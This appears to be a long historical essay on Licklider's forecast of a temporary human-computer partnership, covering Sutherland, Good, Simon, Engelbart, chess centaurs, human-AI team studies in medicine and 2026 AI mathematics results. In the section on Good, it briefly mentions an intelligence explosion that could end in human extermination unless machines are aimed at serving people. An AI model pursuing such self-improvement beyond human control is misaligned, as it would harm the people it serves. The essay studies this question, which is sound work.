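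Ivan Sutherland, who took over the office from Licklider in 1964, said publicly that the great interest in on-line systems could not last forever. "On-line" then meant that a computer responded directly to people or equipment, while a user of an "off-line" system handed in a job and waited. Sutherland was giving the opening talk at a symposium on on-line systems in Los Angeles in February 1965, which drew 768 people. Eric Burgess printed the talk in the proceedings, *On-Line Computing Systems* (1965).

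Sutherland's main example was the laboratory where a mathematician and a computer prove theorems together. He thought it would become useless once a machine could prove new theorems by itself. He applied the same argument to programming. Programmers at the time were excited about systems that let them write and correct programs at a console, but Sutherland thought these systems would be "unnecessary" if somebody wrote a program that could write programs and people could simply state their problems to it.

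The argument must also assume that the machine can prove the theorems mathematicians care about, at least as well as a mathematician and a computer together. Without that ability, the machine could prove a million new theorems by itself and the laboratory would still be useful, because those theorems might all be trivial variations on known results. Somebody also has to choose which theorems to prove. If a mathematician does, he still has a job, but he no longer needs a console, because he can submit the statement of a theorem and come back later for the proof.

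Sutherland also suggested that "perhaps we shall return to off-line systems" as machines got better at working by themselves. Using a computer would then be rather like batch processing in 1960, which Licklider had worked hard to get rid of, except that the user would no longer have to look at the result and correct the next step.

But this works only for people who can state their problem. Licklider also wanted computers to help with formulative thinking, and a person who is still looking for the right question needs to talk to somebody. Sutherland's own picture of programming in 1970 included such a conversation. A user would say he had a problem in numerical analysis, and the machine would ask him a few questions, choose a suitable programming language, and ask what he had really meant when he made a mistake. Sutherland's argument is therefore stronger against the mathematical laboratory,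 where the theorem is already stated, than against the kind of partnership Licklider most wanted.

He also described a use of on-line systems that does not depend on machines being worse than people at thinking. When two engineers design an aircraft, one responsible for the wiring and the other for the fuel tanks, each has to know quickly if the other moves something, and a shared computer can show him the change. They need this however clever the computer is, because the work is divided between them. A machine that designed the whole aircraft would end the need because it would replace both engineers.

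Sutherland was vague about dates. He expected on-line programming to be commonplace by 1970, and thought general-purpose automatic problem-solvars might "perhaps" come into use soon afterwards, a few years before 1980, the date the Air Force estimated. Yet he expected man-machine systems to be replaced only in the "distant future", when computers would sense and act on the physical world directly. People would then be part of the world the computer dealt with rather than its partners.

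He looked forward to a time when machines would do the work and people would be free to do only what they wished. He did see a problem in how a society would recognise anybody's contribution, or decide what to pay people for, when nobody had to do unpleasant work. Licklider's 1960 paper has no comparable discussion of what people would do after the interim.

Walter Bauer, who spoke after Licklider, gave people a more lasting role. Bauer was president of Informatics, which co-sponsored the symposium with the University of California. He estimated that on-line computing was 1 per cent of all computing in 1965 and would be about half in five years and nearly all in ten. In his example, a staff officer wants a list of airfields in five western states that would still have 80 per cent of their fuel and oil after an enemy attack. The computer shows him a list of categories, he picks one, and it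 shows him the next list. The officer's only remaining job is selection, which Bauer said "must be left to him".

Bauer gave no reason why the officer "must" choose. He may have meant that only the officer knows what he wants to find out, which is true as long as the officer is the one asking the question. But a computer in charge of defending the airfields could work out for itself that it needed to know about the fuel.

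### Good's sudden ending

I. J. Good expected much the same sequence as Licklider. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he suggested that until somebody built an ultraintelligent machine, people and machines working very closely together would perhaps perform the best intellectual feats. In remarks in *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he divided their talents in the usual way, giving machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination.

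Good was less sure about the partnership than Licklider, who had written that people and computers "will" make the main advances. He was more definite about what would end it. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument then runs as follows:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better at it than any person.
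3. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.
4. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

In Licklider's account, machines could take over human jobs one at a time and in any order, but in Good's, the job of designing machines matters most, because machines that can design better machines will soon be able to do everything else. On Good's account, the partnership could seem stable until shortly before it ended.

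How long the partnership lasts depends on how quickly machines improve. Suppose a person and a machine each do half of some intellectual work, and the machine's output then doubles repeatedly while the person's stays the same. The person's share falls to a third, then a fifth, then a ninth, and after ten doublings it is about a thousandth. If each doubling takes 20 years, this decline takes two centuries, and several generations of people have useful careers. If each takes a month, the decline takes ten months. Good did not know or state how long a doubling would take. His argument assumes that better designs keep yielding further improvements, though each one might be harder to find than the last.

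Licklider's friend Marvin Minsky also doubted that machines would stop at the human level. In an essay from the late 1960s, which *The Mind of the Machine* excerpts, he called it unreasonable to think that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. This is a problem for anyone who hopes for a lasting partnership of equals, because engineers have no particular reason to stop improving a machine once it matches people.

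In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted that once machines could design better machines, people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to them and would no longer need to work. He wrote that whether this led to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing would be to first give the machines the aim of serving human beings. A year later, Licklider said that people would set the goals, at least in the early years, but he did not elaborate.

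### Simon and comparative advantage

Herbert Simon made bolder forecasts about machines than Licklider but still expected people to go on working. In 1960, in an essay on whether machines would manage corporations, he predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to replace people in every job in an organisation. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He thought people would still have jobs because of comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do the tasks for which he gives up the least other output, even if another worker is better at all of them.

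Suppose a machine can draft 5 research questions or plot 30 graphs in an hour, and a person can draft 1 question or plot 1 graph. Each works 10 hours a day, and the laboratory needs 20 questions a day and as many graphs as possible.

| Arrangement | Questions | Graphs |
|---|---|---|
| The machine works alone | 20 | 180 |
| The person plots graphs and the machine does the rest | 20 | 190 |
| The person drafts 10 questions and the machine does the rest | 20 | 240 |

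In the time the machine takes to draft one question, it could plot six graphs, while the person could plot only one in the time he takes. If the person drafts ten questions, the machine has two more hours, enough to plot 60 graphs. The laboratory is therefore better off with him, even though the machine is better at every task.

The reasoning is correct, but a person who keeps his job for this reason may not be able to live on the pay. His whole day is worth two hours of machine time, so if the laboratory can rent a second machine for 5 dollars an hour, it has no reason to pay him more than 10 dollars a day.

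The example also assumes that his questions are as good as the machine's and take none of its time to use. If the machine spends more than 12 minutes explaining each task to him and checking the answer, ten questions take more time than the two hours he saves. The laboratory would then get more done without him. Comparative advantage therefore gives people work only if working with them takes less of the machine's time than it saves. Licklider's research on displays and languages aimed to reduce the time that working together takes.

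Simon's workers are not in a symbiosis with machines, which is no criticism of him, since he was answering a question about employment. The person and the machine in the table never need to exchange an idea. The person drafts questions only because the machine's lead is smallest there, and would plot graphs instead if the numbers were different. The person's position is uncomfortably close to that of the operators in a semi-automatic system. People could keep their jobs forever on these terms without making any of the "main intellectual advances" that Licklider expected from the interim.

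### Engelbart's augmentation

Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute described a partnership with no obvious end. His 1962 report was about augmentation, or making people better at understanding and solving complex problems. He treated the person as one part of a system that also included language, artifacts such as computers, methods of working, and training. *Synthetic Expertise* (2022), a paper on people working with artificial experts, explains that the system carries out some processes through the person alone, some through the artifacts alone, and some through both. For example, a person writing a report might choose the argument, let the computer print the pages, and work with it to find a missing figure.

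Licklider's improvements were nearly all to the computer. Engelbart also wanted to improve people by giving them better methods and teaching them to use them. This could make the partnership last longer, because the machine would have to catch up with people who were also improving. But training can improve people only so much, and new machines do not need schooling as people do. The partnership would last forever only if people could keep improving at about the machine's pace.

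The historian Thierry Bardini, who sees machine thought as a basic stage in Licklider's idea of evolution, put "coevolution" in the subtitle of his book on Engelbart. On this view, Engelbart expected people and their tools to go on changing each other, while Licklider expected the partnership to give way to machine dominance. This is a fair account of their difference in emphasis.

In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, Richard Tong describes the same difference as one between a teammate and a tool. He thinks researchers have been arguing about these two metaphors ever since. The metaphors suggest different outcomes for the partnership, although Tong does not draw this conclusion. A teammate, unlike a tool, can learn a person's job and take it over, so a partnership with a computer that behaves like a teammate may end with the computer in charge.

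Engelbart avoided this ending mainly by not giving the computer the kind of work that leads to it. *Synthetic Expertise* says that he never envisioned artifacts doing any of the high-level thinking, and argues that they are now becoming able to. Nothing in his scheme prevents them from doing it. The processes that artifacts carry out alone could multiply until the person had very little to do but was still the "human" part of the system. Augmentation has no end date because its purpose is to help people, who will presumably always want help. That is a good reason to keep building such systems, but it doesn't determine whether people or machines will do the best thinking.

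### Partnership without an ending

Other writers have described the partnership as permanent. John Kemeny, a computing pioneer and president of Dartmouth College, imagined people and computers as two living species, each completely dependent on the other for survival. According to Time's *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, he saw the computer as a new form of life dedicated to pure thought. People look after it by supplying electricity and spare parts and building more computers.

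Kemeny's version of the partnership is much closer to the fig tree and the wasp than anything Licklider proposed, because each side needs the other. But humans contribute maintenance, while machines do the pure thinking, so Kemeny could have accepted Licklider's concession in full. His partnership is also no more secure than Licklider's. It lasts until machines can run a power station and a factory, which is another human ability that an engineer might want to give them.

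Later admirers of Licklider usually described the partnership he proposed without mentioning that he expected it to end. After Licklider died in 1990, Robert Taylor reprinted the 1960 paper and the one the two men had written together in the Systems Research Center's *In Memoriam* (1990). Taylor's preface presents them as examples of Licklider's ideas about "how computers could enhance human problem-solving" and calls the first a guide for decades of research. It does not mention Licklider's forecast that machines would eventually manage without people. The omission is understandable in a memorial, and anyone who read on would reach the forecast within three pages.

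Some human factors specialists have since revived the idea under the name "neo-symbiosis". They want designers to treat people as part of a computer system's architecture, and they think the idea's potential is still unrealised. *Synthetic Expertise* also gives people a fixed place in Licklider's scheme, describing him as expecting computers only to help with the preparation while a person did the thinking. This is a reasonable summary of the early years, but it leaves out his expectation that computers would find their own procedures and that machines would eventually think alone.

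Tong's January 2026 review departs furthest from the text. He calls Licklider's vision a "deep, co-equal partnership" and never mentions the interim or the concession. "Co-equal" does not fit any period Licklider described, because people would lead during the interim and machines would dominate afterwards. The two might be equal for a while as machines overtook people, but Licklider did not say so.

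Tong suggests that the partnership could last if a person worked with the same AI long enough to treat its answers as his own intuitions, so that the two formed a single thinker. He hopes this would avoid the mistakes people make when they have to decide whether to trust an outside adviser. It might, but it would not keep the person useful. If all the good intuitions came from the AI, it would do just as well alone. A person who accepted the answers as his own would also be less likely to notice when they were wrong.

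The same review cites a 2021 study in which Fügener and colleagues concluded that people working with an AI can lose their "unique knowledge", meaning whatever they know that the AI does not, without being aware of the loss. The partnership can therefore weaken because people become more like the computer, as well as because the computer becomes more like people. Licklider worried about what computers could not yet do, and in 1960 he had no reason to worry about this loss.

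Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist whose work Tong also describes, offers a better defence of a permanent human role. He treats automation and human control as separate scales and wants systems that are high on both, whereas designers often assume that more automation must mean less control. A modern digital camera, for example, measures the light and steadies the image automatically, but the photographer still decides what picture to take, and doesn't have to be better than the camera at measuring light to do so.

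On this view, people could keep control because they choose to, even after machines think better than they do. Licklider's forecast does not rule this out, because he conceded only that machines would dominate in thinking. The camera is an easy case, though, since the photographer can look at the picture and see whether he likes it. Someone who has to approve a plan he can't understand has much weaker control, even if nothing happens without his approval.

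Some researchers have seen symbiosis as a goal that computers have yet to reach. *Modern Machine and Deep Learning Systems* (2021) argues that even advanced systems may create only an illusion of it, and proposes machine learning as the way to achieve it. If so, symbiosis is far behind Licklider's timetable. He also assumed that a separate advance in artificial intelligence would end the partnership, at least ten years after it was ready. If the same learning methods make a computer a good partner and also let it work alone, computers may be able to work alone soon after they become good partners, and people would have much less time to use the partnership.

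## When a person still improves on the machine alone

For any one kind of work, Licklider's interim ends when a machine does the work better alone than with a person's help. Until then, the person and the machine do better together than either would alone, which researchers call complementarity or synergy. This is a much harder test than whether the machine helps the person. A pocket calculator helps an accountant with arithmetic, for example, but the pair fails the test because the accountant doesn't improve on the calculator's results.

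### A reviewer and a machine

Suppose a machine answers questions and a person reviews every answer. The machine is right with probability p. The reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. The team gets a question right if the machine was right and the reviewer didn't spoil the answer, or if the machine was wrong and he corrected it:

team's score = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c

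Suppose the machine is right with probability p, and a human reviewer corrects a fraction c of its errors but spoils a fraction s of its correct answers. The reviewer then adds (1 − p)c to the team's accuracy and subtracts ps. The team therefore beats the machine alone only when (1 − p)c > ps, or equivalently when p < c/(c + s).

Take a reviewer who corrects 30 per cent of errors and spoils 5 per cent of right answers. His threshold is 0.30/0.35, or about 0.857. This is how he does on 10,000 questions as the machine improves:

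| Machine alone gets right | Errors he corrects | Right answers he spoils | Team gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 900 | 350 | 7,550 |
| 8,000 | 600 | 400 | 8,200 |
| 9,000 | 300 | 450 | 8,850 |
| 9,500 | 150 | 475 | 9,175 |

At p = 0.70 the team scores 0.755 and beats the machine alone, but at p = 0.95 it scores 0.9175 and does worse. The person has not got worse. He still catches the same share of errors, but the machine now makes fewer of them and gives him more right answers to spoil. For the team to beat the machine at p = 0.95, he would have to spoil fewer than one right answer in 63. At p = 0.99 the limit is one in 330.

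Complementarity also requires the team to beat the person working alone, which is harder than beating the machine alone when the person is the stronger partner.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a closely related result in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person, and the team always keeps an answer the two agree on. Then the team is more accurate than either partner alone exactly when the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrules it.

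They also counted doctors' decisions in seven clinical studies. In each study the doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision, so the counts show how often they corrected the AI and how often they spoiled its answers. Two of the studies work out as follows:

| | Knee scans, 12 radiologists | Bowel videos, 21 endoscopists |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| AI alone (p) | 0.80 | 0.73 |
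| Share of AI errors corrected (c) | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Share of right AI answers spoiled (s) | 0.20 | 0.055 |
| Threshold, c/(c + s) | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Team | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The radiologists were much better than the endoscopists at catching the AI's errors, but they made its results worse because they also rejected one in five of its correct answers. The endoscopists accepted its correct answers. If they kept working the same way, an AI would have to be right more than 88 per cent of the time to do better without them.

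Doctors and AI together did better than either alone in three of the seven studies. In all three, the doctors working alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI, while in the other four, the AI was more accurate. Seven studies is a small sample, and the researchers simulated the AI in five of them.

### Where the formula does not apply

The formula assumes that the person reviews every answer, but he can review only the doubtful ones. Suppose the machine that gets 9,500 questions right flags 1,000 answers as doubtful, including 400 of its 500 errors. If the same reviewer checks only the flagged answers, he corrects 120 errors and spoils 30 right answers, so the team gets 9,590 right. The machine is right on only 60 per cent of the flagged questions, well below the reviewer's threshold.

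Referring only doubtful cases to a person could keep people useful long after they should have stopped checking everything, but the machine has to identify those cases. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that achieving complementarity through deferral is computationally infeasible in general, though a rough rule may be good enough for a particular job. The person's share of the work also shrinks if the machine gets better at the doubtful cases.

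The two rates could also change as the machine improves. Its remaining errors may be subtler, so that the reviewer catches fewer of them, but he may learn to trust the machine and spoil fewer of its correct answers.

More importantly for Licklider, the formula assumes a question that has a right answer. Someone has to choose that question, and this is part of what he called formulative thinking, the work he most wanted computers to join. A reviewer who can't improve a single forecast may still have a say in what the forecast is for. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) contrasts chess and weather forecasting, where people can define the problem fairly well, with urban planning, where they disagree about what would count as a good solution.

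People may also require a human check for reasons other than accuracy. A patient may want a doctor to approve the treatment, and a court may want somebody to hold responsible if it goes wrong. Turchi and colleagues stress that some decisions need a clear chain of accountability. These are real reasons to keep a person, but doing so can reduce accuracy. With the machine that gets 9,500 right, having the reviewer check everything loses 325 right answers. Like comparative advantage, such requirements might keep the reviewer in work without extending Licklider's interim.

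### Chess

Chess is the best-known case of a human-computer partnership that worked and then stopped working. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. In June 1998 he tried playing with a computer, which he called "advanced chess". He and Veselin Topalov each used a computer in a six-game match in León, Spain, which ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers.

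The computers seem to have cancelled Kasparov's advantage in calculation. But neither man played against a computer working alone, so the match could not show whether a person and a computer together were still stronger than the computer alone.

A 2005 "freestyle" tournament on the Playchess website was a proper test because anyone could enter with any combination of people and computers. Teams of people with computers did better than the strongest machines playing alone, including Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. They were skilled at getting the programs to examine the right positions and at deciding which program to believe. In the formula, a high c and a low s do not require a strong chess player.

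Chess players call teams of humans and computers centaurs, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has borrowed the word to describe a "centaur phase" in software. Accounts of when centaurs lost their advantage in chess range from about 2014 to 2017. In a 2014 freestyle event, centaurs won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. This suggests people were still useful, but the totals are weak evidence without the number of games each side played. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) says AI alone had passed even the best centaurs by 2017, which is consistent with the change having happened as early as 2014.

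Counting from the 2005 tournament, centaurs were ahead of machines playing alone for between 9 and 12 years. The true period was longer, because a strong player could surely have improved on the weak programs of the 1980s. It began when programs became good enough to help a strong player, but nobody has dated that point precisely.

Correspondence chess should show when human help stopped mattering. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use computers, so every serious player works with one. In recent world championship finals, the great majority of games have been draws. This is good evidence that a player's judgement now seldom gives him an edge over an opponent with a similar program.

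It is weaker evidence that his judgement adds nothing to the program. Chess may be a draw when both sides play well enough, in which case a team slightly stronger than its program would also draw nearly every game. A direct test would enter programs alone in the same finals, with the same time for each move.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Chess is only one game, and it has an exact score. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked at many kinds of task, pooling 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

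On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

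In one set of experiments, researchers used the same design for two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds, and the AI was equally accurate at both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was right equally often on both tasks, so the results differed because people corrected it better on one than on the other. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, though people who are worse overall could still help if they knew when the AI was wrong.

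These experiments hardly tested Licklider's division of labour. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination also did slightly better than the better partner, but that gain too could have been due to chance.

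They also tested people who had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzes the same 74 papers and finds that teams tended to do better when participants found out whether their answers had been right. AI explanations were associated with gains when people had this feedback and with losses when they didn't. The evidence for this difference is tentative, but it makes sense, since people who never find out when the AI was wrong can't learn when to overrule it.

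### Newer AI, same pattern

Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's language models. In October 2026 the same three researchers published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI, which produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and they will keep adding new studies. The first published run covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

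People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on much less evidence, because only 171 of the comparisons included a test of the AI alone. Leaving out unusual experiments reduces the loss to −0.20. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, so some errors by the agents probably remain.

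The new analysis gives some support to Licklider's division of labour. Compared with both people alone and the better partner, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers warn that this finding is exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

Both analyses include only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so the models they cover are older than the ones people now use. Stronger models would raise p, and the formula then predicts larger losses for a person who keeps reviewing everything the same way.

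### Doctors working with AI

Medicine has some of the best trials of human-AI teams, because researchers have randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI and then tested the AI alone on the same written cases.

In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through cases with or without a language model. The model made almost no difference to their scores, although it did far better by itself. The doctors may not have known how to use it, so researchers in Pakistan trained 58 doctors first. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a very large gain, though the model alone still beat the doctors who used it.

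Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) changed the AI instead. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, they instructed a version of GPT-4 to compare its diagnoses with the doctor's, list the disagreements and criticise both. The fourth trial was *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, in which Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 participants difficult kidney cases. Those in one group saw suggestions from GPT-5 after answering alone.

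| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors without AI |
| Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | 11.5 points above doctors with AI |
| GPT-4 as a colleague, 2026 | 75% | 85% (AI first) or 82% (doctor first) | 87% |
| Kidney cases, 2026 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

Doctors with AI did not beat the AI alone in any of these trials. They came closest in the GPT-4 trial, where the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The scores are not comparable from row to row, because the first three trials graded the doctors' reasoning while the last counted correct diagnoses.

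In that trial, the AI was supposed to diagnose independently of the doctor. In a sample of cases, its diagnoses included all three of the doctor's 48 per cent of the time when the doctor answered first, but only 3 per cent when the AI answered first. It seems to have been influenced by what the doctor had written, which would limit its use for correcting the doctor's mistakes.

The kidney trial shows in more detail how a team does worse than its AI alone. Doctors began with a wrong answer in 178 cases where GPT-5 was right, and corrected 85 of those answers. Seeing the AI's answer did them almost no harm, since only 1 of their 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

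But the doctors left 93 answers wrong that GPT-5 alone would have got right, and these count as spoiled in the formula. GPT-5 was right in at most 247 of their cases (the 178 plus the 69 they already had right), so they lost at least 38 per cent of its right answers. At that rate, even doctors who corrected every AI error could improve only on a machine that was right less than about 73 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 was already more accurate than that.

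Reviews of many studies reach similar but less precise conclusions. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, finds that AI can help clinicians, junior doctors more than senior ones, but that human-AI teams rarely achieve full complementarity. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, looked at studies that tested doctors, AI and both together, and found that the team did not always beat the AI.

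### Pooling diagnoses

If a group combines its answers by a rule, no doctor has to decide whether to believe the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses on over 2,100 written cases. Groups of people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made different errors, which partly cancelled out.

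This is the best evidence here that people can still add something to a strong machine, but a simple example shows how the effect may be limited. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 per cent of the time, people do so 70 per cent of the time, and all of them make errors independently. If two people and the AI decide by majority vote, the group is right 89 per cent of the time, less often than the AI alone.

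If four people can overrule the AI only when all four disagree with it, the group's score rises to about 95.4 per cent. People much weaker than the AI can still improve on it, but here it takes four of them to gain less than half a percentage point. If they tend to make the same mistakes as one another, they may gain nothing.

### Comparisons without teams

Some striking results from 2026 compared AI with doctors rather than testing the two as a team. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft's system was more than twice as accurate as generalists on complex cases. In a study by researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, an OpenAI model beat two experienced physicians in a test using the records of real emergency patients (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*,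 2026).

Such studies measure p and the doctors' own accuracy but not c or s, so nobody can tell from them whether a doctor working with the same AI would have done better or worse than the AI did alone. Their findings do make complementarity less likely, given the results of the earlier experiments in which the AI was the stronger partner.

Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, collected 4,609 studies published up to September 2025. Bentegeac and colleagues cite the review's finding that language models beat people in only 33 per cent of head-to-head comparisons, and less often when the task was realistic or the doctors were experienced. Many of those models are now well out of date, but the finding about realistic tasks still matters, because whoever wrote up a case has already done much of the work of selecting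 the relevant facts.

Results on paper may also fail to carry over to patients. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied clinics in Nigeria. Academic reviewers preferred the treatment plans that health workers had made with AI, but physicians at the clinics saw little or no improvement. The study tested whether AI helps health workers, not how well the AI would have done alone.

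In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that AI alone would probably surpass doctors working with AI at some cognitive tasks, and could be ready for some clinical work by 2030. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, relies partly on the 2024 meta-analysis. They also blame doctors' distrust of advice from algorithms, which raises s in the formula, and the skills doctors may lose when they no longer practise them, which lowers c. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and two of the four have financial interests in medical AI, according to Medical Economics.

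The head of the American Medical Association, John Whyte, replied that physicians "have to be in the loop", according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Many people would not, perhaps with good reason, since somebody has to examine them and explain what is happening. But this argument is about what patients want from a doctor, and doesn't rebut the essay's claim that the doctor may make the diagnosis worse.

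## Where the forecast stands in 2026

Licklider gave only one date for machines thinking alone, 1980, and it was wrong. By then Harpy could recognise about a thousand spoken words, and R1 was starting to configure orders for one computer manufacturer, but no machine could plan an Air Force campaign on its own. A computer did not beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997.

### Problems of military significance

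When Karpathy reread the 1960 paper in December 2023, he wrote that the Air Force estimate "evokes a snicker today". He suggested that people say "20 years away" when they have no idea. He was not sure that machines had reached the predicted level even by 2023. Computers had made commanders better informed, but as far as he knew, people still made the military decisions. SAGE had divided the work between people and computers in much the same way.

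Less than three years later, machines were clearly solving at least one kind of military problem. In *The Silent Consensus*, the published version of an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball (2026), head of strategic futures at OpenAI, described how AI systems had found critical vulnerabilities in some of the internet's core infrastructure, which people were urgently trying to repair. A hostile army could use such flaws as easily as a criminal could, so finding them surely counts as problem solving of military significance. If 2026 is roughly the right date, machines reached this point 66 years after Licklider's paper instead of 20.

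It is less clear who makes decisions to use force. According to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. Because he was talking about the future, his argument fits Karpathy's impression that officers still decide, but it is weak evidence. Armed forces seldom publish how often officers overrule a computer's suggestions, so outsiders can't tell whether officers are making the decisions or only approving them.

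### The main intellectual advances

Licklider's claim that people and computers together would make the main advances has held up much better. Karpathy thought the prevailing arrangement since 1960 had been for computers to do the busy work and people to do the thinking. He also gave Licklider credit for the "thinking centers", which he compared to cloud computing. He was less impressed by Licklider's picture of a team sketching together on a large shared display, since most people ended up alone with a keyboard and mouse. By Karpathy's reckoning, speech recognition took 62 years instead of the predicted 5 to become good enough for casual use.

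Physics and biology fit the claim well, since nobody could have sequenced the human genome without computers, but mathematics fits it badly. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) calls mathematics the last field in which one person with a pencil could still change everything. His example is Andrew Wiles, who worked in an attic for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof Wiles published in 1995 was surely one of the main intellectual advances of the interim, and it depended very little on computers.

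Even in the sciences, computers mostly calculated, stored and plotted. This relieved people of the chores that took up most of the time Licklider recorded in his diary, but he had also wanted computers to help work out what question to ask. He was right that people using computers would make most of the advances, but less right about how closely the two would work together.

Licklider expected the partnership to be ready in 1965. Counting from then, the interim has lasted 61 years, about four times his estimate of 15. That is within his range of 10 to 500 years, but the range is so wide that almost any outcome would fall inside it.

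Karpathy's assessment is now out of date in one important respect. He wrote that computers had begun to "make a dent" in thinking itself only in the previous year or so, but by the end of 2026 they had done far more.

### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of papers on open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the company gave a model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them. The model completely solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average and cost very roughly 100 to 1,000 dollars. The complete solutions cover about 6 per cent of the problems the model tried, so most were still too hard for it.

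*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives a wider count that includes work from other sources. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

The AI results don't appear to be skewed towards conjectures that a single counterexample can refute, even though a computer can search for one very quickly. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had found over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's release was also about a fifth.

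The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. Just before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035.

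Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reprints Alpöge's account of working with Claude. Alpöge wanted to combine two quite different ideas that had already worked together in a simpler setting, so he guided Claude to a situation resembling that setting. He says Claude then came up with dozens of steps that astonished him and, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline covers less than six weeks and begins with a result that OpenAI had announced on 6 October.

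In Licklider's scheme, the person would lead throughout and the computer would do the routine work. Alpöge chose the problem and the approach, but Claude then did much of the heuristic work that Licklider had reserved for people.

The proof does not show whether Claude needed Alpöge. In August, Anthropic described an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but proved something else about the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Alpöge and a colleague examined that work only afterwards. Three months later, Claude succeeded with Alpöge guiding it. The success may have been due to his guidance, to new ideas that OpenAI published in between, or to improvements in Claude. Sutherland's mathematical laboratory is already more or less useless for the problems OpenAI's model solved in October, as he predicted, but the Riemann proof still came out of something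 like it.

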